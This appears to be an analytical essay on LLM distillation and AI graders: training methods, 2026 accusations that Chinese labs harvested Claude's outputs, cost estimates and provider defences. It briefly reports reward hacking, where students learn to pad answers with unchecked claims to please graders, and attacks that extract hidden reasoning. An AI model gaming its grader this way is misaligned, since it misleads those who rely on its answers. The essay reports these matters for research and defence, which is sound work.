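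Li and colleagues conclude that a good teacher must reason similarly to the student and have some ability the student lacks. A model that scores higher than the student doesn't necessarily meet either condition. A model from the 7-billion-parameter family did make a good teacher for an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter student after further reinforcement learning had taught the larger model something new.

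Other experiments support this. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the highest-scoring of several teachers was the least effective. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two almost equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. Training a student on the briefer one with a related method lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, possibly because a smaller model needs the steps that the teacher had learned to skip.

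A common remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers first, so that the two models' likely tokens overlap more. But Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's scores become less reliable later in an attempt, and this remedy doesn't fix that. A grade given at the end of a long agent session is also imperfect, but it can be based on whether the software works or the order arrived, and it doesn't require the teacher to predict thousands of the student's tokens.

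### A copy of the student that has read the rubric

The teacher can also be the student itself with extra information. In the method from *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, the student learns from a frozen copy of itself that has read the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues found this method about as good as GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

The student's loss is halfway between forward and reverse KL. If the student writes out its reasoning before answering, training ignores the reasoning, because the copy's reasoning may refer to a rubric that the student has never seen. Showing the copy a reference answer instead of the rubric gave results 2 to 3 percentage points lower, probably because a single answer shows only one way to meet the criteria.

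Before training, the student models scored 43 to 46 points higher in medicine when given the rubric. After training without it, they kept about a fifth of that gain. In science, they kept about a ninth of the gain from the rubric.

There was also less damage from reward hacking. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model count and check the medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's responses:

| Version | Claims per response | False claims |
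|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| GRPO with GPT-4o-mini | 38.4 | 45.1% |
| Learning from the copy with the rubric | 25.8 | 35.1% |

The student became less accurate with both methods, which fits the earlier finding that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. Removing the grader eliminates its mistakes but doesn't fill the gaps in the rubric.

A better grader changes the result. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, GRPO scored 39.2% on the science test, compared with 35.9% for the copy. In medicine the two were nearly equal, at 36.7% and 36.8%. So a developer who can afford a strong grader can gain something from its grades that the student's own reading of the rubric doesn't provide.

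### Merging a laboratory's own specialists

Laboratories now use on-policy distillation for more than making models smaller. Reinforcement learning in one field often makes a model worse in another, which researchers call the see-saw effect. A laboratory can avoid this by training a separate model for each field, but users want one model that handles all of them.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a way to combine specialist models. The laboratory fine-tunes a general model, then makes several copies and trains each to specialise in one field, using whatever reward suits that field, such as answer checks for maths or rubrics for creative writing. The general model then becomes the student. It attempts tasks from every field, and the specialist in each task's field scores every token of the attempt.

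Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining specialists in maths, software engineering and following instructions. They used a model with 30 billion parameters and a scale on which 0 is the general model and 1 is the specialist in each field:

| Method | Average over three fields |
|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning in one field after another | 0.78 |
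| Copying the specialists' text | 0.82 |
| Adding together the specialists' parameter changes | 0.86 |
| Reinforcement learning in all fields at once | 0.88 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 |

The lead over the best alternatives is modest. On the software test, for example, it is 1.6 percentage points, or 8 of 500 tasks. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another study in which carefully tuned copying did just as well, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains. The method also doesn't clearly save computing overall. The student needed only about 25,000 to 30,000 attempts to level off in two of the fields, but the three specialists had already made about 500,000 attempts between them.

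Convenience may be a stronger reason to use the method. Separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, each with its own settings, and if one run fails, only that team has to start again. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have adopted the method. The merged student for MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, beat its specialist teachers on five of seven tests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using more than ten teachers. It also describes comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary, because scoring only the written token made training unstable.

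Adding teachers takes little extra computing, because only one grades each attempt, but all of them have to be stored. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes twelve specialist teachers with 250 billion parameters each, which are too large to fit on the GPUs together. The system keeps all twelve in ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPUs one at a time.

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that these teachers are usually the same size as the student. This fits Li and colleagues' two conditions, since each specialist started as a copy of the student and then learned something new. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger and stronger outside model, the student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below the 54.5% it had before distillation. The score fell below 1% with a version of the method that compares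 the teacher's 64 most likely tokens.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the developer can get from the teacher, how often the student already succeeds and whether a program can check the results.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Access to the teacher's text only, and a small budget or a student that almost never succeeds | Copying |
| Some successes, and answers that a program can check | Copying, then reinforcement learning with answer checks |
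| Some successes, but quality that only a reader can judge | Copying, then reinforcement learning with a strong grader |
| A teacher with available probabilities and a similar way of reasoning | On-policy distillation, after some copying if the styles differ |
| Good rubrics, but no affordable strong grader | Learning from a copy that has read the rubric |
| Several specialists trained from the same model | Multi-teacher on-policy distillation |

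Copying is a sensible first step in most of these cases, because it takes little compute and makes the later steps work better. It's also the only option here that can easily teach the student a fact it doesn't know. If the student is already competent, a developer should first test copying on a small sample, since text from an unsuitable teacher can make the student worse.

The case for AI grading is strongest when a developer wants better reports, advice or fiction and can reach a frontier model only through a paid interface. Most such work can't be checked against a known answer, and the interface doesn't supply the probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. If the developer can write good rubrics, a run with the rubric-reading copy costs little and gives a baseline. Paying for a million frontier grades makes sense only if a short trial with such grades beats that baseline according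 to a separate grader, both with and without the rubric.

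## Who trains with AI graders, and what is known of rivals' models being used

Several large developers have published training recipes that include AI graders, usually models they built themselves. The evidence that some also use a rival's model comes mainly from Anthropic, which says Claude was a target, and from the US government. Both say far more about copying than about grading.

### Laboratories that grade with their own models

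DeepSeek used AI judgement sparingly for R1, its reasoning model of early 2025. Programs checked the maths and code. V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, judged helpfulness by comparing pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and trained a separate reward model on them. It used that model's scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

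By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was using a language model to grade answers directly. According to Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, DeepSeek built V3.2 by training six specialist models with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning one model on text they generated, and finishing with a single GRPO run on a mixture of tasks. It used fixed rules to score the reasoning and agent tasks, and a language model to grade general requests against a rubric for each prompt.

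Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 (2025) grade its own answers to open-ended requests. K2 wrote several answers to each request and compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Some criteria were general, human annotators had written others for particular kinds of task, and a few banned known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer was good. Wang and colleagues later planted much the same self-praise as a fault in their experiments. Moonshot also kept retraining K2 as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgement would keep up with its writing, but warned that the rubrics might still favour confident answers to ambiguous questions.

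Zhipu AI trained GLM-4.5 (2025) on both AI grades and scores from a reward model trained on human preferences, in a stage called general reinforcement learning. The grader used one kind of rubric for questions with a definite answer and another for the rest. GLM-5's training also included a general stage, after separate stages for reasoning and for agent tasks.

These developers all grade with programs or fixed rules where they can and use AI graders for the rest, mostly conversation, writing and advice. Lambert says in the same conversation that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. In the newest recipes, grades may affect the final model only indirectly, by training a specialist model that the laboratory later merges into it through on-policy distillation.

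### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Using a rival's model as the grader takes the same software as using one's own, but it usually breaks a contract. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. Providers of closed models have long banned customers from using the models' outputs to build competing models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, academics and small developers worried about those terms in 2022 and 2023, but providers took no action against the smaller ones.

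Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Only DeepSeek's included grading. Anthropic said that in some of those exchanges DeepSeek gave Claude a rubric and made it "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". In others, DeepSeek sought Claude's reasoning on various tasks or used it to rewrite politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship.

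According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax instead wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools, and Moonshot also wanted data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. Lambert estimates that their exchanges would total 150 to 400 billion tokens if each was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long. That would be plenty of text to copy, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion tokens.

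DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges is small for a training run. At the illustrative budget's 1,024 grades per update, it would cover about 146 updates if every exchange were a grade, or only 14 if each of ten criteria took a separate call. A small student can improve noticeably in 146 updates, but R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, about 35 times DeepSeek's total.

The figure of up to 150,000 verdicts from Claude fits better with training a grader. Constitutional AI used about 318,000 comparisons to train its preference model, and DeepSeek used only 66,000 pairs to train R1's helpfulness model. A developer could train its own grader on Claude's verdicts, then use it to mark millions of attempts without querying Claude again.

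Claude's explanations would be more useful than its scores for training a smaller grader. Liu and colleagues found that small graders are more robust when they learn from a larger grader's reasoning as well as its scores. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes developers asking a strong model to explain its whole evaluation method, including its criteria for quality, how it finds errors and how it weighs different factors.

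The brief also lists two related methods. A developer can ask the stronger model to criticise and improve another model's reasoning, or train a discriminator to tell the two models' answers apart, as Ye and colleagues did with GPT-5-Chat. The brief names no companies, and it notes that every method it lists also has innocent uses, which makes misuse hard to detect.

### Thompson and Lambert on reinforcement learning

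The argument over how much this matters intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, argued in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* that distillation had become more valuable over the past year because reinforcement learning had become more important. He wrote that Chinese laboratories "can simply use frontier labs models as teachers" instead of building environments from scratch. He thought it was equally mistaken to credit all of their success to distillation and to deny that it gave them a big advantage.

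Lambert replied that Chinese laboratories were not using Fable or the other strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He argued that graders are messy, so the gain would be small, and that the strongest models cost too much to use this way. He thinks distillation matters mainly in the earlier supervised fine-tuning, where a developer might use about a million prompts with high-quality answers. He acknowledged Anthropic's report about DeepSeek, but judged from the numbers that it was probably a small training experiment or an attempt to get an internal model started.

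Thompson and Lambert are partly talking about different things. A frontier model can save a developer from building an environment by supplying finished solutions for the student to copy, or it can help build one by writing the tasks and tests. If it only grades, the developer still needs the tasks and somewhere for the student to attempt them. Thompson never mentions grading, but Thompson's sentence could cover all three uses. Lambert's objections about messy graders and cost apply mainly to grading. Anthropic's February post gives more support to the other two uses, since it says the laboratories wanted either good answers to train on or tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

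Lambert's conclusion about grading is probably right for the February figures, but cost is a weak reason for it. At 8.4 cents each, the budget's price for Fable, 150,000 grades would cost about $12,600, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. The messiness of graders isn't a decisive reason either. It makes every AI grader less useful, but stronger graders did better in most of the experiments on reward hacking, so a developer whose own model is weaker would still have a reason to want Claude's grades.

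Lambert's better argument, in his February essay, is that a live reinforcement learning run was "extremely unlikely" because DeepSeek's use was spread over so many accounts. A live run needs grades for every update, so it stalls if Anthropic closes the accounts, while a developer collecting verdicts to train its own grader can stop for a week and carry on. Anthropic did say that DeepSeek's traffic was coordinated in a way that suggested an effort to improve throughput and reliability, but any large job would need both, whether or not it was a live run.

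### The September 2026 threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers and accused seven Chinese companies. The table sets them beside the February figures:

| Company | February report | September report | Use of Claude as a grader, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | None described |
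| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | None described |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Rubric grading, in February's report only |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Judging model outputs and scoring training data |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Judging some answers |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total | None described |
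| SenseTime | Not named | No total | None described |

The increase is weak evidence about grading, because Anthropic describes most of these exchanges as a source of training text. Anthropic says that Alibaba fine-tuned its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the exchanges for training.

Zhipu is the clearest case of a company using a rival's model as a grader, though the model may not have been grading a student. Anthropic says that Zhipu used Claude to judge model outputs, to score and filter training data, and to write tasks, solutions and tests. In a campaign on cybersecurity, Zhipu had another American company's top model attempt hacking challenges, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. A developer can use grades like these to select which of a teacher's answers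 to copy through supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require the student to attempt the tasks. Anthropic thinks Zhipu probably used Claude's outputs throughout its training, but doesn't say that the grades served as rewards. Grading seems to have been a small part of what Zhipu did with Claude, since it used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected.

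Xiaomi's case is closer to grading a student model's own output. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved conversations between users and its MiMo models, ran them through Claude, and used the results to make data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Claude also judged the quality of some answers. If all 400,000 requests had been grades, they would have covered about 390 updates of the illustrative budget, but Anthropic lists several other uses, such as reconstructing users' software environments.

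The report supports Thompson's broader claim more than February's did. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, and Zhipu's tasks and tests are the main parts of such an environment. In both cases, Claude would have saved some of the engineering work Thompson had in mind without grading any attempts during training.

It also weakens any argument that a live run was impossible. DeepSeek's alleged traffic in July averaged about ten exchanges a second, while Prime Intellect's large run produced fewer than three finished attempts a second. A developer with access to Claude at DeepSeek's alleged rate could therefore have had it grade every attempt in such a run as it arrived. The report does not say that DeepSeek did so.

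### The US agencies' advisory and the replies

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) and StepFun, another Chinese developer. They alleged that these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

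The executive summary doesn't mention grading. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, software engineering and mathematics among Moonshot's targets. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports an allegation that MiniMax extracted "reinforcement learning data". That phrase could mean grades, but could just as easily mean tasks, tests or worked solutions.

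The advisory also contradicts Lambert, who wrote in the summer that Fable 5 probably came too late to serve as a teacher for Kimi K3. According to both SecureWorld and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies say that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support either side. In the one period for which it breaks down Moonshot's traffic, the vast majority went to Opus models. The only attempt on Fable that it describes is Zhipu's, which Zhipu gave up. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out. But even if they are right, K3 could have learned from Fable's answers without receiving any grades.

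The White House made the same accusation about K3 earlier in the summer, and researchers objected that it had offered no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) in the South China Morning Post. The Next Web says none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called it a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry said the claims were groundless and had no legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. These replies address the general accusation of theft, so they don't help establish whether anyone used Claude to grade a student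 model.

### What would settle the question

Anthropic could probably tell from its own records whether DeepSeek was training a student on Claude's grades as they came in. In a GRPO run, the requests would come in groups that share a task and a rubric. If the run repeated its tasks, the same tasks would come back later with new attempts, which should gradually change as the student learns. A developer training its own grader could instead send answers from many models in any order, with no steady improvement, and would be more likely to ask for a full explanation with each score.

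Timing would be weaker evidence, because an asynchronous run sends requests more or less continuously, like any other large job. It would also help to know what share of the 150,000 exchanges involved grading. If a tenth did, the grades would cover only about 14 updates, which would almost rule out a serious run. Anthropic could publish that share, the number of different tasks and the number of attempts at each without revealing how it detects misuse, but neither of its reports includes these figures.

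The accused companies could settle the matter more directly by publishing their training logs, which would show which model supplied each reward. DeepSeek already had its own graders, so even proof that Claude's grades were used in a live training run wouldn't show that they made much difference. To measure the difference, someone would have to train two copies of the same student on the same tasks, one with Claude's grades and one with grades from DeepSeek's own model, and compare them using a separate grader.

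## How much of a frontier model can be copied cheaply

A developer who copies a frontier model pays for access to the teacher, for the student's computing, and for tasks, environments and engineering. Access is often the smallest of these costs. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens written, that much text would cost $160,000. The million short grades budgeted earlier would cost $86,000.

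Pretraining costs far more than the illustrative run of a million short attempts. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2,500 times as many as that run. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed, this would take 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost $9.4 million at $3.39 an hour. A developer can skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model, but the student then begins with only that model's knowledge.

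| Cost | What a strong teacher can save | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the teacher | Nothing, since this is the price of copying | Fees, and the trouble of getting accounts if the provider forbids the use |
| The student's computing | Part of the pretraining, and some of the trial and error in reinforcement learning | A base model, the student's own attempts and failed experiments |
| Tasks, environments and engineering | Drafts of tasks, solutions, tests and rubrics, and the time of human graders | Sandboxes, repairs to environments that the student exploits, and staff |

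A teacher that only grades saves the developer less than one whose text the student can copy, because the student still has to write every attempt and the developer still needs the tasks. The estimates below are for training on copied text, so they probably overstate what grades alone could save.

### Several-fold, but probably not tenfold

Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation can make a tenfold gap in computing several times smaller but doesn't close it. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

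Some of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on R1's text. These distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH, the set of competition problems. The savings differ so much between the two tests that neither figure can be applied to ability in general.

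The broader evidence is thin. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests they have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Votes on everyday questions probably miss much of the difference on hard ones, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Because neither training tokens nor parameters convert neatly into computing, the evidence supports no estimate much more precise than "several-fold".

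### What small students keep

Epoch AI's essay also gives the scores of R1's student models, which DeepSeek released in early 2025. DeepSeek trained them to copy R1's text, without grades or any reinforcement learning afterwards.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
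| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores fairly well on MATH and poorly on everything else. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The largest student kept 80% of R1's margin above guessing, the 7-billion-parameter student 52% and the smallest 19%. The active-parameter column also understates R1's size. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so a student with 32 billion has far less room for facts.

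These scores are now out of date, at least in mathematics. In the comparison of eleven teachers described earlier, Qwen3-4B-Thinking came within four points of R1. But accuracy still rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 students that Javaheri and colleagues trained by copying.

A student can easily copy a narrow skill when it already has most of the knowledge the skill requires, as with the model that improved at school maths after training changed thirteen numbers. Broad ability includes knowing an enormous number of facts. The student has to see those facts in text and needs enough parameters to store them. OpenAI's mini models are often weak at recalling such facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

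Grades are even better suited than text to teaching narrow skills. They can make a student reliable at a task it already sometimes gets right, but in Yue and Vance's experiments they taught it almost no new facts.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how far followers get by all methods combined, including copying. Since January 2026, the gap has averaged four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This equals 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap has widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

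Open models do worse on other measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate results for hacking skills and for a test in which models reason about photos of IKEA furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions aren't available to train on.

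| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| LessWrong post, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| LessWrong post, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks fits Epoch AI's warning that distilled models may do well on a chosen set of tests and worse in general. That difference isn't proof of copying, because developers can also tune a model to public tests without a teacher. Anthropic says that Zhipu took hacking skills from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index but is still half a year behind the frontier. It might have been further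 behind without the copying, but targeting the skill evidently didn't close the gap.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes copying matter less

Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final ability. Copied text still helps a model get started in a new field, such as the research physics in the CritPt benchmark, where American laboratories are far ahead. The developer must then spend a long time generating and filtering more data itself, and then do its own extensive reinforcement learning.

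Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further in a blog post, arguing that Chinese laboratories would lose little without access to American models. Copied text mostly provides a cold start, meaning enough early success for reinforcement learning to work on. A developer without a teacher could instead sample many attempts, fine-tune the student on the best ones and repeat, though this would take more computing. DeepSeek had already trained R1-Zero without a cold start. Millidge thinks the harder problems are building varied environments that the student can't exploit, reducing the checker's errors and coping with stale attempts.

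Figures from Anthropic's chief science officer support the premise. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the losses beside scores on an index of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability index |
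|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored far above GPT-4o with the same loss, and both reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, which was much better at predicting text. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, likewise rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. So the later stages of training clearly matter a great deal.

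A copier doesn't necessarily have to repeat the original model's reinforcement learning, because copying a strategy can take far less computing than finding it by trial and error, as in Thinking Machines' experiment. R1's small students gained much of their mathematical ability this way. But Thinking Machines' student had access to the teacher's probabilities, and R1's students had access to its full reasoning. The companies behind the leading closed models now withhold both, which strengthens Lambert's position more than the growth of reinforcement learning does by itself.

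Millidge's argument is also strongest where a program can check the answer. R1-Zero learned to reason about such problems without a teacher, but this is much weaker evidence about essays, advice or large software projects with vague requirements, where the checker is itself a language model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger grader reduces errors on those tasks. More reinforcement learning may therefore make a teacher's text less valuable and its grades more valuable.

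### The case that copying drives catching up

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view. It argues that American models help at every stage of training, and that one Chinese developer's gains then spread as others distil from its models. On grading, it argues that almost any model can verify that 1 + 2 = 3, but only a very capable one can judge whether a student has converted a whole codebase to another programming language.

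CNAS infers the size of the benefit largely from companies' behaviour. It argues that several well-funded companies went to great lengths to get this data, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't paying off. Their effort shows that they expected some benefit, but data this cheap could be worth getting even for a small one. CNAS also points out that China has a less developed industry for expert data and training environments. Millidge replies that China has plenty of experts, and that companies copy models because people are slow and expensive. CNAS and Millidge both describe distillation as a way to save money on tasks and data, and they differ mainly on how hard it would be to do without it.

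*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, charts the American lead on Epoch AI's index. Read from the chart, the lead was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation".

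The timing also fits badly with the idea that Chinese developers narrowed the gap mainly through mass extraction. Most of the narrowing happened before 2025, while the three US security agencies date the large campaigns from late 2024 and Anthropic's counts are from 2026. The gap grew in 2025, while the alleged campaigns were under way. This doesn't rule out a large effect, because Chinese developers could have copied text from GPT-4 and similar models earlier without anyone counting it.

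Some details in the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, which makes the strongest claims for distillation, conflict with the models' release dates. Its list of the teachers that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period. R1 itself came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list.

Training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, would isolate the data's effect. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that training runs at this scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

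### When an open-weight grader is good enough

A developer who loses access to Claude or GPT can still download a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro to use as a grader. In the illustrative budget, it cost a quarter as much as a frontier grader. Once the developer has a copy, the model's owner can't change it mid-run, and it supplies the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. The strongest model is often not the best one to copy, as Lambert also notes, so copying may not depend on access to closed frontier models.

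If models' ability to judge improves at about the same pace as their general ability, restricting access to closed graders sets a follower's grader back by roughly four to seven months. That could matter for long agent tasks or new fields of research, where only the newest models can recognise good work. It would matter much less for judging a chatbot's manners or a summary of a medical article.

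### Chips and export controls

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips. It says that copying models at scale also requires these chips, so restrictions limit both copying and ordinary training. It adds that much of China's fast progress depends on American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as evidence that the restrictions have failed.

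Collecting text needs hardly any chips, because the provider's machines do the writing. CNAS makes this point when it says that distillation spares Chinese developers' scarce computing. Training on the text doesn't need many either. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude. For a student with 32 billion active parameters:

6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations

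At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that takes about 13,300 GPU-hours and costs $45,000. A cluster of 512 GPUs would finish in just over a day.

The argument is stronger for the steps other than copying. The student needs a pretrained base model, and the developer needs computing for experiments, reinforcement learning and, eventually, serving customers. The Frontier Model Forum writes that a student's abilities depend partly on the computing available to train it. Grading depends on chips more than copying text does, because the student has to write all its own attempts. Generating a million agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, even at the optimistic speeds assumed earlier.

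The strength of Anthropic's second claim depends on how much distillation helps. If copying cuts the compute needed several-fold, it could hide much of the damage that a tenfold shortage of chips would otherwise do, but the controls would also hold followers back less than they would without copying. If Lambert and Millidge are right that copying does little, Chinese progress is better evidence of Chinese skill, and the importance of reinforcement learning makes chips matter more.

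### If algorithms matter more than computing

Kaplan's article complicates all these positions. He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing to recent gains in ability, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

As algorithms improve, a follower needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold, counting post-training and looking at the most efficient model to reach each level. If the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's computing can match today's frontier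 model after 12 × log 10 ÷ log a months. If distillation also cuts the computing the developer needs to a third, the 10 in this formula becomes 3.3.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Wait without distillation | Wait with a threefold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 5 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 3.5 months |

The faster algorithms improve, the less time distillation saves. The highest estimate of the rate of improvement is doubtful. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post objected that this estimate rests mainly on models such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computing to make up for poor efficiency. But Kaplan has said that public estimates of Claude's computing are usually too high, which suggests faster progress than Epoch AI's figure.

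The table's figures depend on the follower getting new algorithms as they appear. A teacher's answers and grades don't contain these algorithms, so followers learn them from papers, new staff and their own experiments, which require computing. Epoch AI cites a fast example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, but it doubts that such borrowing can make up for a tenfold gap.

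### What the 2026 defences change

Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sees technology as a way to deal with distillation. Both leading American companies have since published results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90–99%. This data is measured in reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026) reports a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Anthropic can only count distillers it has found, so the true reduction could be smaller.

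OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed in November. In OpenAI's tests, attacks that tried to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, 2026). For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% (DoNews, *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降*, 2026). One defence checks whether the commands the model sends to outside tools contain its reasoning. Another deletes the stored reasoning if a user edits an earlier message.

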